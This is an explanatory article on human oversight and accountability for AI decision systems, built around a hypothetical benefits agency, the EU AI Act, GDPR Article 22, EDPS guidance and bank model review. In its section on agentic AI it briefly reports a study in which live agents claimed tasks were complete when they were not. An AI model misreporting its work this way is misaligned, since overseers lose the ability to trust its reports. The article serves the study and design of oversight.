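# Accountability programmes in the human oversight of AI: review functions, AI Act duties and responsibility within organisations

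## What accountability programmes and human oversight are

An accountability programme is an organisation's standing arrangement for checking how its AI systems perform, deciding who answers for them, and ensuring that their answers have consequences. Human oversight is narrower and covers how people monitor an AI system in use and can disregard or reverse its outputs, or stop it. Organisations want both largely because software now helps to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and is sometimes wrong.

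Human oversight is also a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, requires those who build the riskier systems to design them so that people can oversee them (Article 14), and those who use such systems to assign oversight to competent people (Article 26(2)). The Act's 68 definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include neither human oversight nor accountability, so the meaning of both terms has to come from practice and scholarship.

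### A benefits agency as the example

In a hypothetical example of these roles, a public benefits agency buys a system that reads each application for aid and recommends whether to grant it. The system consists of a model, which turns the applicant's details into a recommendation, and the software and screen through which people use it. A caseworker sees the recommendation next to the file and makes the decision.

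The provider is the software company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the agency, which uses the system under its own authority. The overseers are the caseworkers, who watch the system in use and decide whether to accept its outputs. The review function is a model review team of a few analysts, who neither built the system nor decide claims. They check how well it performs and report what they find. The senior manager is the director of benefits, who approved the purchase and can suspend the system. One body can hold two of these roles. If the agency had had a system built and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

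Regulators use cases similar to this one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a system that works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives a similar example in its guide to human oversight, in which the system proposes an amount of aid for a family and a public official must validate it against the information held on the family's circumstances. However, a companion guide from AESIA (2025) describes the aid system as setting both access and amount directly. In that version, no official reviews the system's decision before it applies to the family, so any protection for the family must come from elsewhere.

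### Oversight without accountability, and the reverse

Human oversight is a power people hold while a system is running. AESIA describes three forms of it. Participation means a person can step into every decision cycle, which AESIA concedes is often impossible or undesirable. Control means people can intervene during the system's life cycle and monitor its operation. Command is power over the system's activity as a whole, including the choice not to use the system in a given situation. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect. It is less favourable towards review after the fact, since harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. Its rule of thumb is that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more verification and governance the system needs.

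Accountability is a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is the standard account from the study of public administration, set out in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about European institutions rather than software. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

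Scholars disagree about the last element, consequences. Some would count a relationship as accountability once the actor has reported and the forum has debated the report. Bovens disagrees, because without possible consequences the actor is merely supplying information. The forum need not actually punish anyone. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman may win redress for people without any formal power to punish, and because a forum can also approve and reward. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot stop it, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency.

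This definition excludes transparency and consultation, which are often called accountability. If the benefits agency posts its system's error rates on a website, it is being transparent, but no particular body has to read, question or judge them. Consultation gathers views before a decision, whereas actors give account afterwards. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The mechanism is the more useful sense for a programme, because an outsider can find out whether it exists.

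The agency could have oversight without accountability. Suppose every caseworker can overrule the system with one click, but nobody ever asks why they did or did not. A caseworker might catch the error when the system wrongly marks a family for refusal, but if not, no caseworker, manager or supplier would have to answer for the family's loss.

In the version where the system sets the amount itself, the reverse can happen. No official can step in before the payment goes out, yet the director might have to appear before a parliamentary committee every year, explain the error figures and risk dismissal. That is accountability in Bovens's full sense, but the family still had nobody who could correct the decision at the time.

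Records connect accountability programmes to human oversight. A forum can question a caseworker only about decisions that were recorded, so AESIA wants the system to log both its proposed action and the action the responsible person finally took.

### The three parts of a programme

An accountability programme consists of a review function, a written assignment of responsibilities, and a route by which findings lead to action. Each supplies part of the relationship that Bovens describes. The written assignment identifies the actor. Without it, the caseworkers can blame the system, the director can blame the caseworkers, and the agency can blame its supplier. The review function gathers the facts, asks questions and reaches a judgement about the model. Like the audit office, it can expose a failing but cannot correct it, so the programme also needs a route from findings to action. In the benefits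 agency, a rule might require any serious finding to reach the director within a week. The director would then have to repair, restrict or suspend the system, and any decision to do none of these would go to the agency's board with reasons.

The phrase "accountability programme" is descriptive and has no legal standing. The AI Act's term is "accountability framework", which Article 17 requires providers to include in their quality management system, the written policies and procedures they must keep for complying with the Act. AESIA recommends that both providers and deployers adopt a "governance model", a structure that brings together business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, with procedures for supervising the system, regular risk assessments and training. The two overlap considerably, but AESIA's model doesn't specify who must act when an auditor finds a fault, so an agency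 could adopt every element of it and still have no procedure for getting the fault fixed.

EU policy on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, comes closer on written responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a commitment under which providers must define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not govern high-risk systems, so it would not bind the benefits agency or its supplier. The point about resources still applies to them, because a review team without access to the case files cannot carry out its responsibility.

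### Three levels of checking

People can check a single decision by an AI system, the system's performance over many decisions, or the conduct of the organisation that uses the system. A check at one level is a poor substitute for a check at another.

Suppose the agency handles 40,000 applications a year, shared equally among 100 caseworkers. The system wrongly recommends refusal 3% of the time for most applicants, but 9% of the time for the 2,000 with irregular earnings. Each caseworker sees about 20 of these 2,000 applicants a year and, on average, slightly fewer than two wrong recommendations among them. Even at the 3% rate, a caseworker would see two or more about 12% of the time by chance, so one who spots and corrects every error still has little reason to suspect a pattern. The review team, examining all 2,000 files, would find about 180 wrong recommendations instead of the 60 expected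 at the 3% rate, a gap too large to be due to chance.

However, the team's figures do not help an applicant whose file is being processed now. Only someone who reads that file can correct the decision before the letter goes out.

Suppose the team reports its 180 errors, but the director, who has a savings target to meet, files the report and changes nothing. The caseworkers and analysts have done their jobs, so the failure lies in the organisation's conduct. To find it, someone has to establish who knew what, when they knew it and what they did about it. This should be someone who doesn't depend on the director, such as a board, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court.

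AESIA's participation and control correspond roughly to the first two levels. Command does not quite match the third, because command is the organisation's power over its system, and the third level is a check by someone else on how the organisation uses that power.

### High-risk systems and the AI Act's timetable

The AI Act sets duties according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from banned practices down to minimal risk. It gives applications for public benefits as an example of why the EU wanted rules, since it may be hard to tell whether a system has unfairly disadvantaged someone. High-risk systems are legal but carry the strictest rules of any permitted use. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a regulated product, or the product itself, as with some AI in surgical robots. Or it may serve a purpose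 listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes sorting job applications, scoring credit and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits.

The benefits agency's system falls under Annex III even with a caseworker involved. According to datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, not a criterion for it. The system's influence on the decision matters more. In the Commission's examples, a tool that translates applications is exempt, as is one that summarises medical reports which the case handler must then review. A tool that flags applications for a fraud investigation is high-risk, even though a person takes over from there. The European Commission's *Guidelines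 on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment as a draft until 23 July 2026, so details may change.

Providers and deployers do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. The original date was 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both:

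- duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027;
- duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The stated reason is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records that the two European standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. It dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, the EU's authoritative record, shows that Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

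A public agency may have even longer to comply. The duties generally apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system is treated as on the EU market once the first unit of its type and model is placed there. If the provider has sold the same product unchanged since 2026, an agency that buys it in 2028 can therefore use it for about two years before the high-risk duties apply.

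Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. That seems fair for the high-risk dates, but at least one other change is substantive for overseers. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The Commission also lost its power to impose a common template for post-market monitoring plans, in which providers set out how they will collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

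### Where oversight should rest

People who accept these definitions still disagree about whom oversight should mainly rely on. Some favour the trained person at the screen, who knows the case and can override the system before a decision takes effect. Others favour a separate review function, because they think a model's failures become visible only across thousands of decisions. A third group holds that nobody will act on findings until a named manager has to answer for the system and stands to lose something if it fails. Those who doubt that any organisation will report candidly on itself want external auditors to check it.

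## The view that oversight belongs to a trained person who can override the system

Much of EU law supports this view. The AI Act makes human monitoring of the running system a central safeguard for high-risk uses, and Europe's data protection authorities have spent years working out what the person doing it needs to be effective.

The simplest argument for relying on such a person is timing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Checking a sample of decisions afterwards costs less, but people whose files fall outside the sample may never get errors corrected. If the system wrongly recommends refusing aid to a family whose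 rent is due on Friday, a caseworker who reads the file on Tuesday can prevent the arrears, whereas an audit six months later can at best lead to compensation.

A caseworker can also notice facts that the system lacks. The EDPS gives the example of an automated welfare system handling a claim where income records contradict the applicant's declaration, or where nobody has documented the applicant's hardship. Ideally the system would refer such cases to a person, but automated systems are often poor at detecting when a case is beyond their competence, so an agency that relies on these referrals will miss some of the cases that most need a person's attention. A caseworker who reads the whole file can spot the contradiction and telephone the applicant.

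Finally, the applicant can reason with her. An applicant may argue that a payment in March was a loan from a relative, not income, and the caseworker can accept the argument or explain why she doesn't. The Dutch data protection authority relies on this possibility in its draft guidelines, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. The authority believes people need an explanation of an automated decision partly so that they can ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the result.

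Supporters of the view do not claim that human oversight can make every system safe. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS denies that human oversight is a "silver bullet" and adds that an organisation should not put a system into production if people must intervene frequently to prevent harm. The view is therefore strongest for systems that are usually right but occasionally and unpredictably wrong.

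### From data protection law to the AI Act

The legal idea is older than the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The version of the article that the EU's highest court interpreted in 2023 allowed such decisions only if a contract with the person made them necessary, EU or national law authorised them, or the person explicitly consented. In each case, the person had to be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

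The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation might escape the rule by having someone click "approve". The data protection authorities tried to close it in their 2017 guidelines. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats their test. Under this test, oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the person weighs other factors before deciding on the system's recommendation, the decision is not solely automated. According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the relevant data include anything the affected person adds.

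The Dutch authority addressed practice in more detail. Its consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human intervention. The final guidance, published in July 2025, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A caseworker who sees only the model's input data could not meet this standard, even if she had full authority to override the system.

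The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) then considered how much an automated output can influence a decision before it counts as the decision itself. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

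The CJEU rejected that argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", so calculating it was itself an automated decision. On a narrower reading, SCHUFA could have called its score mere preparation and avoided the duty to explain it. That duty would have fallen on the bank, which did not have the information. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

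After the SCHUFA ruling, if the benefits agency's caseworkers followed almost every recommendation to refuse aid, an applicant could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The argument might fail. The result in SCHUFA rested on a factual finding about what banks did (commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case also involved a separate company that calculated the score, whereas the agency runs the system and makes the decision itself. Nor does a high rate of agreement prove that caseworkers are deferring to the system, because those who check every file carefully will also usually agree with a system that is usually right.

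### What Article 14 requires

The GDPR's rule applies to whoever controls the personal data, who may have no influence over how the software works. Article 14 of the AI Act adds a duty for the provider. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page first requires that a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, be designed and built so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A provider would fail this requirement if it sold the agency a system that sends refusal letters before anyone can open the file.

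Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers both the intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as caseworkers approving files in batches to save time. Oversight matters especially where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, for instance on data quality and accuracy. The legislators thus treated the overseer as an additional safeguard rather than a substitute for a sound system.

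Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that hides the recommendation until the caseworker has opened the applicant's documents, but only the agency, as deployer, can limit how many files she handles in a day.

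Lawyers disagree about whether the agency would have to do so. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must specify oversight measures but that the Act does not oblige deployers to implement them. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives some reason to doubt this, because it requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(3) also preserves their freedom to organise their resources for the purpose of "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to assume that they will implement them. A reluctant deployer could exploit the wording, but it does not clearly make the provider's measures optional.

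### What the caseworker must see and be allowed to do

Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act states these abilities in general terms. Much of the practical detail below comes from the EDPS, whose recommendations address EU institutions and do not bind a national benefits agency.

Under point (a), the caseworker must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Her screen might display a warning that the system is less reliable for applicants with irregular earnings, and mark each affected file. It should also show when income records conflict. She must be allowed to set such a file aside, ask for more evidence and report a suspected fault to someone who will investigate it.

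Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The overseer must be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. In one design that the EDPS describes, the overseer records her own view before the system shows its answer. In the agency, the caseworker would see the application and supporting documents and enter a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. She would need permission to work more slowly. The legal duty is modest because it requires only awareness, and a person can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it.

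Point (c) covers correct interpretation of the output. "Refuse: 82%" could mean that the system is 82% confident in refusal, or that the applicant resembles past applicants of whom 82% were refused, and the caseworker has to know which is meant. The EDPS recommends confidence scores, along with plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasons for each decision. The caseworker should be able to open the records behind a stated reason and ask a specialist when the reason makes no sense.

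The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model look sound, and may not cover the unusual cases in which oversight matters most. Sometimes the provider cannot supply a good explanation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model, and finds that gaps in the information passed from one company to the next can make it hard for the deployer to oversee the system.

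Under point (d), the caseworker must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Rejecting a recommendation should be as easy as accepting it. It should not take a two-page form and a supervisor's signature if accepting takes one click. "Reverse" also implies that the caseworker can act after a decision is made, so she should be able to withdraw a refusal that has already gone out.

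Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. In the benefits agency, a safe state would be one in which waiting applications pass to caseworkers for manual processing, not one in which every pending payment stops. The EDPS recommends that operators have "stop-the-line" authority to pause the entire system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault. An agency might hesitate to let each of its 100 caseworkers do this. Since the Act requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, the agency could probably let any caseworker stop the system for her own files and give a duty supervisor the power to stop it for everyone.

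Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who knows a colleague's conclusion may be influenced by it. The EDPS notes that two simultaneous assessments made without knowledge of each other reduce this risk.

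The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A mistaken match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the second check from some of the most serious cases. Paragraph 5 does not cover the benefits agency, because its system does not identify people from biometric data. The EDPS nevertheless recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individual rights, such as the withdrawal of funds.

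### Competence, training, authority and support

Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, deployers must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The legislators did not say how much of each is necessary.

Competence means knowing the work itself. A benefits caseworker must know the rules well enough to decide a case correctly without the system, or she has no basis for disagreeing with it. That skill can fade if she spends years confirming recommendations. The EDPS therefore recommends periodically testing operators on decisions they make without automated support.

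Training covers the particular system, and the EDPS would include how it works, examples of its failures, the procedure for rejecting an output, the tools for regaining control and the purpose of the human task. An overseer also needs to know which kind of error is worse. For example, wrongly refusing a family money for food is usually worse than paying a small sum in error, and a caseworker who understands this will spend more time on refusals. Training can also go out of date because the model's weak points may change when the provider updates it, so the EDPS recommends reassessing the oversight procedure at each update.

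People who oversee a system need to be able to use their authority to override it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal power to override the classification. According to the EDPS, however, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS recommends writing the power to override into the job description, which would at least let advisers cite it if a manager objected.

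Support includes time, staff and management that backs the overseer's judgement. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work. Each caseworker at the agency currently handles about two applications per working day. If the agency cut the team from 100 to 25 because the system had made the work faster, each caseworker would handle about eight a day and have less than an hour for a file that she used to study for half a day. Article 26(2) sets no figure that the agency could use to check whether this is still enough.

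Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, internal policies and targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS adds a condition that is not in Article 26(2), that overseers need "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. Even if an agency trains a caseworker and gives her all the controls described in Article 14, it can undermine both by judging her on the number of claims she closes.

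Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's wider governance. This is a serious weakness in the view as enacted, because the case for a trained person depends on her working conditions, and the Act leaves those mostly to an employer that may have bought the system to save labour. The role can also expose her to unfair blame. The EDPS cautions against making overseers scapegoats and recommends looking for the underlying causes of each failure.

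### In the loop and on the loop

Two common ways for a person to oversee a system are human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. In the first, the system cannot complete a decision until a person acts. In the second, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The agency's caseworkers are in the loop as long as every letter needs their decision before it goes out. They would be on the loop if the system granted and refused aid automatically while they monitored a list of recent decisions and could cancel any of them within a day.

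Article 14 does not prescribe whether the person should be in the loop or on the loop. The power to override an output most naturally fits a person in the loop, and the power to stop the system fits a person on the loop, but a provider can design a system that allows both. If nobody considers an applicant's case before a refusal takes effect, the decision looks solely automated, and the agency would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The agency therefore has a reason to keep caseworkers in the loop for refusals even if it automates approvals.

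The two arrangements tend to fail in different ways. A person in the loop sees every case but may start approving them routinely. Wagner and Kuebler (2025) argue that such oversight should move beyond "human approval" towards a collaboration in which people and systems offset each other's weaknesses. A person on the loop has to notice when something goes wrong, even though most things go well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control that the EDPS quotes, Lisanne Bainbridge described how organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine's work. A caseworker avoids this difficulty only when she has information the system lacks, for example from talking to the applicant.

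### AI agents and limits set in advance

Both arrangements assume that a person can step in at an identifiable moment. AI agents, which pursue a goal by planning and carrying out many steps with little supervision, weaken that assumption. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Each refusal of a meeting has a good reason, such as a full calendar or short notice. Over a week, however, most of the declined requests come from students who need supervision, because students tend to ask late. The leader would never have approved that pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

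She could review every step, but that would save her little work over answering the letters herself. Reviewing only the overall pattern would keep the agent useful, but she would discover the neglected students only after they had been harmed. The benefits agency would face the same choice if it bought an agent that requested documents, sent reminders and closed files when applicants did not reply. Each closure might follow the rules while people without a stable address steadily lost their claims.

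Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a system that only makes recommendations. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance which events should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. Both may be missing when an agent acts in unfamiliar situations or takes irreversible steps, such as sending money or disclosing a confidential document. They conclude that Article 14(4) presupposes a form of control that is difficult to establish for agents. Article 14 would apply to an agent that decided on benefits, but not to every agent.

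Baum and colleagues propose to add what they call anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits before the agent acts. The person responsible for the agent writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and their order of priority;
- the actions, tools and data it may or may not use;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
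- the conditions under which it must hand control back to a person.

The agenda for the benefits agent might let it request documents but never close a file. It might also tell the agent to treat a homeless applicant's silence as a possible sign of need, and to hand over the case whenever its uncertainty passes a set level. After the agent has worked within these limits, the person inspects its record for patterns, revises the agenda and starts the next round. Baum and colleagues want to enforce the agenda through a combination of training, restrictions inside the agent's software and external controls, because written instructions alone do not guarantee compliance.

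The scheme has three technical requirements. The agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules, people must be able to read the agent's record against it, and revisions must reliably change what the agent does. Baum and colleagues match these requirements to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4). They leave out awareness of automation bias, although someone who reads long records of mostly sensible actions could easily become complacent. They also leave open whether writing an agenda could modify the system enough for the deployer to take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

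Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the agenda owes an explanation for any harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong. In Bovens's terms, this is a duty to give an account, and compensation remains a separate question. They concede that agendas and inspection records could create an appearance of control that nobody exercises. They also limit their account to a single person in charge of one or more agents and say that it needs further work before it can cover institutions, so it does not yet fit a public agency. They judge that the technology is not ready either, citing a study by Shapira and colleagues that recorded eleven kinds of failure in live agents, some of which reported tasks as complete when they were not. They recommend postponing the use of any high-risk agent that cannot meet the three demands.

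Anticipatory oversight keeps a trained person in charge but makes her less able to notice unexpected facts. The caseworker at the screen could notice them because she was reading the file. Under an agenda, she reads the file during the agent's work only if a condition for handover applies, and somebody had to foresee that condition. Gardhouse and colleagues find the same weakness in emergency shutdowns. Much of the remaining oversight then happens in the inspection afterwards, which looks for patterns across thousands of actions. This is closer to the work of the agency's review team than to a caseworker's work on a single application.

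## The view that oversight belongs to a separate review function

A caseworker who reads one file at a time has little chance of noticing that a model is getting worse. Suppose 3% of the recommendations from the benefits agency's system are wrong in January and 4.5% are wrong by December. Each caseworker handles about 33 applications a month, so the number of wrong recommendations she sees rises from roughly one a month to one and a half. But the monthly total across the agency rises from about 100 to about 150, far more than chance would explain.

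Specialists call this kind of decline "drift", and it often happens because conditions change while the model stays the same. If more applicants start to live on short jobs found through apps, a model built on the files of people with monthly salaries will assess more and more of them wrongly. Bias against a group, such as the agency's applicants with irregular earnings, is just as hard to notice for someone who sees only their own cases. Those who favour a separate review function conclude that somebody has to examine many decisions together, and that this should be a separate job.

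The job takes more work than these totals suggest, because the agency has no list of its errors. The review team would have to draw a random sample of files and decide them again by hand. With 500 files a month, it would find about 15 wrong recommendations in January and 22 or 23 in December. One month like December could be chance, but three in a row would be hard to explain that way. Once the team has found the cause, the supplier can repair the model, whereas caseworkers would keep correcting the same mistake file by file.

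Supporters also doubt that the people who use a model will question it fairly. Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, observed in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and that they concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance. A benefits director with a savings target will probably investigate a model that approves too many claims sooner than one that refuses too many.

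### Green's argument for institutional oversight

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, argues for moving the main responsibility from individuals to institutions. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws, one of which is that people appear unable to do what the policies expect. He made a similar point in 2025 about reviewers of Gmail account bans, who have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

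The other flaw is that if overseers cannot catch a bad algorithm's mistakes, a rule requiring overseers makes the algorithm look safe without making it safe. An agency can then justify adopting a faulty or controversial tool by saying that a person checks every decision. When something goes wrong, the supplier can point out that a caseworker made the decision, and the agency can blame the caseworker for not overriding the system. Green therefore believes that these policies help suppliers and agencies escape accountability.

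His alternative, institutional oversight, has two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. If no evidence exists, the agency would have to produce some by experiment. The benefits agency could give 50 caseworkers a set of old files with known correct answers, plant wrong recommendations in some of them, and measure the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the caseworkers correct.

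The proposal reverses the burden of proof, which is persuasive even to someone more optimistic than Green about overseers. An agency that relies on its caseworkers to catch errors ought to know roughly how many they catch. Democratic approval is harder to apply. A city council could debate one benefits system, but an agency with dozens of models would need a way to decide which ones deserve a debate. Approval is also given before a system is used, so it doesn't cover later drift.

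Green would have agencies keep collecting data after adoption, including data on racial disparities in overrides, because overseers can introduce a bias of their own. If caseworkers give the benefit of the doubt more often to applicants from one group, each override may look reasonable and the pattern will appear only in the totals. A review function therefore has to check the caseworkers' decisions as well as the model's.

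### Laux's institutionalised distrust

A separate review team will not necessarily do oversight well. The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from this worry and distinguishes people who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as caseworkers, from people who can only correct it afterwards, such as reviewers and auditors. Both groups may lack the necessary competence or have the wrong incentives. An analyst on the agency's review team might know statistics but not benefits law, or might soften a report because the director decides on her promotion.

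Laux's remedy, "institutionalised distrust", comes from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections and divide power among institutions because officials may turn out to be incompetent or self-serving. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that such precautions give people good reason to trust the system as a whole. Laux derives six principles from this idea and applies them to the oversight of AI, mainly in public bodies:

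- an institution should justify its use of AI and its form of oversight, ideally with tests of how well the overseers perform;
- reviewers should serve for limited periods, so that they do not grow too close to the people they review;
- groups should make important decisions, in case one member is biased or corrupt;
- no single oversight body should accumulate too much power;
- people who suffer from poor oversight should be able to complain, appeal or go to court;
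- the public should be able to learn how the oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux acknowledges that these principles can conflict. If the agency replaces one of its three analysts every year, it gains some independence but loses a third of its experience each time. Groups can also reinforce their members' errors instead of cancelling them out. Laux doubts that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification makes decisions more accurate, because two people are too few for their errors to average out. He would add a third person.

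His most important reservation concerns evidence. People readily agree that fewer deaths are better, so a safety test has a clear benchmark, but they disagree about what counts as fair. The agency's review team can count wrong refusals and measure how much sooner families receive their money, but it cannot measure how many wrong refusals would be acceptable in exchange for faster payment. Someone with political responsibility has to decide that, and the team should make the choice visible in its report.

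### How banks review their models

Banks have the most developed review functions. They use models to approve loans, value investments and estimate how much capital they need, and a bad model can lose them a great deal of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on managing this risk, with a cover letter titled *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers usually call both documents SR 11-7, after the letter's number. Regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026, but it describes review work in more detail than its successor.

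This view centres on effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if nobody has to answer their report, however good it is. The regulators suggested looking for evidence of influence in cases where a validator's work had led the bank to change a model.

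The table shows the review cycle for a model that scores loan applications. The assignments are typical, but banks divide the work in different ways.

| Step | Who does it | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The model's owner, usually in the business unit that uses it, reports the model; a designated person or team keeps the bank-wide list | Inventory entry with purpose, inputs, limits on use, responsible people and review dates |
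| Ranking by materiality | Risk-control staff, under a policy approved by the board or its delegates | Materiality rating |
| Validation before use | Validators who neither built the model nor use it | Validation report with a summary, main assumptions and limitations |
| Ongoing monitoring | Developers or users run routine tests, and independent staff review them | Monitoring report and record of overrides |
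| Outcomes analysis | Validators, or developers subject to independent review | Comparison of forecasts with actual results |
| Findings | Risk-control staff report to users and senior managers | List of problems with a plan for correcting them |
| Repair or withdrawal | The owner arranges the repair, validators check major changes, and control staff can restrict use | New validation report and updated inventory entry |

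The review team needs the inventory because it cannot review a model it does not know exists. The inventory also helps the team find weaknesses that models share. If five models take an applicant's income from the same outside database, one faulty update could cause errors in all five.

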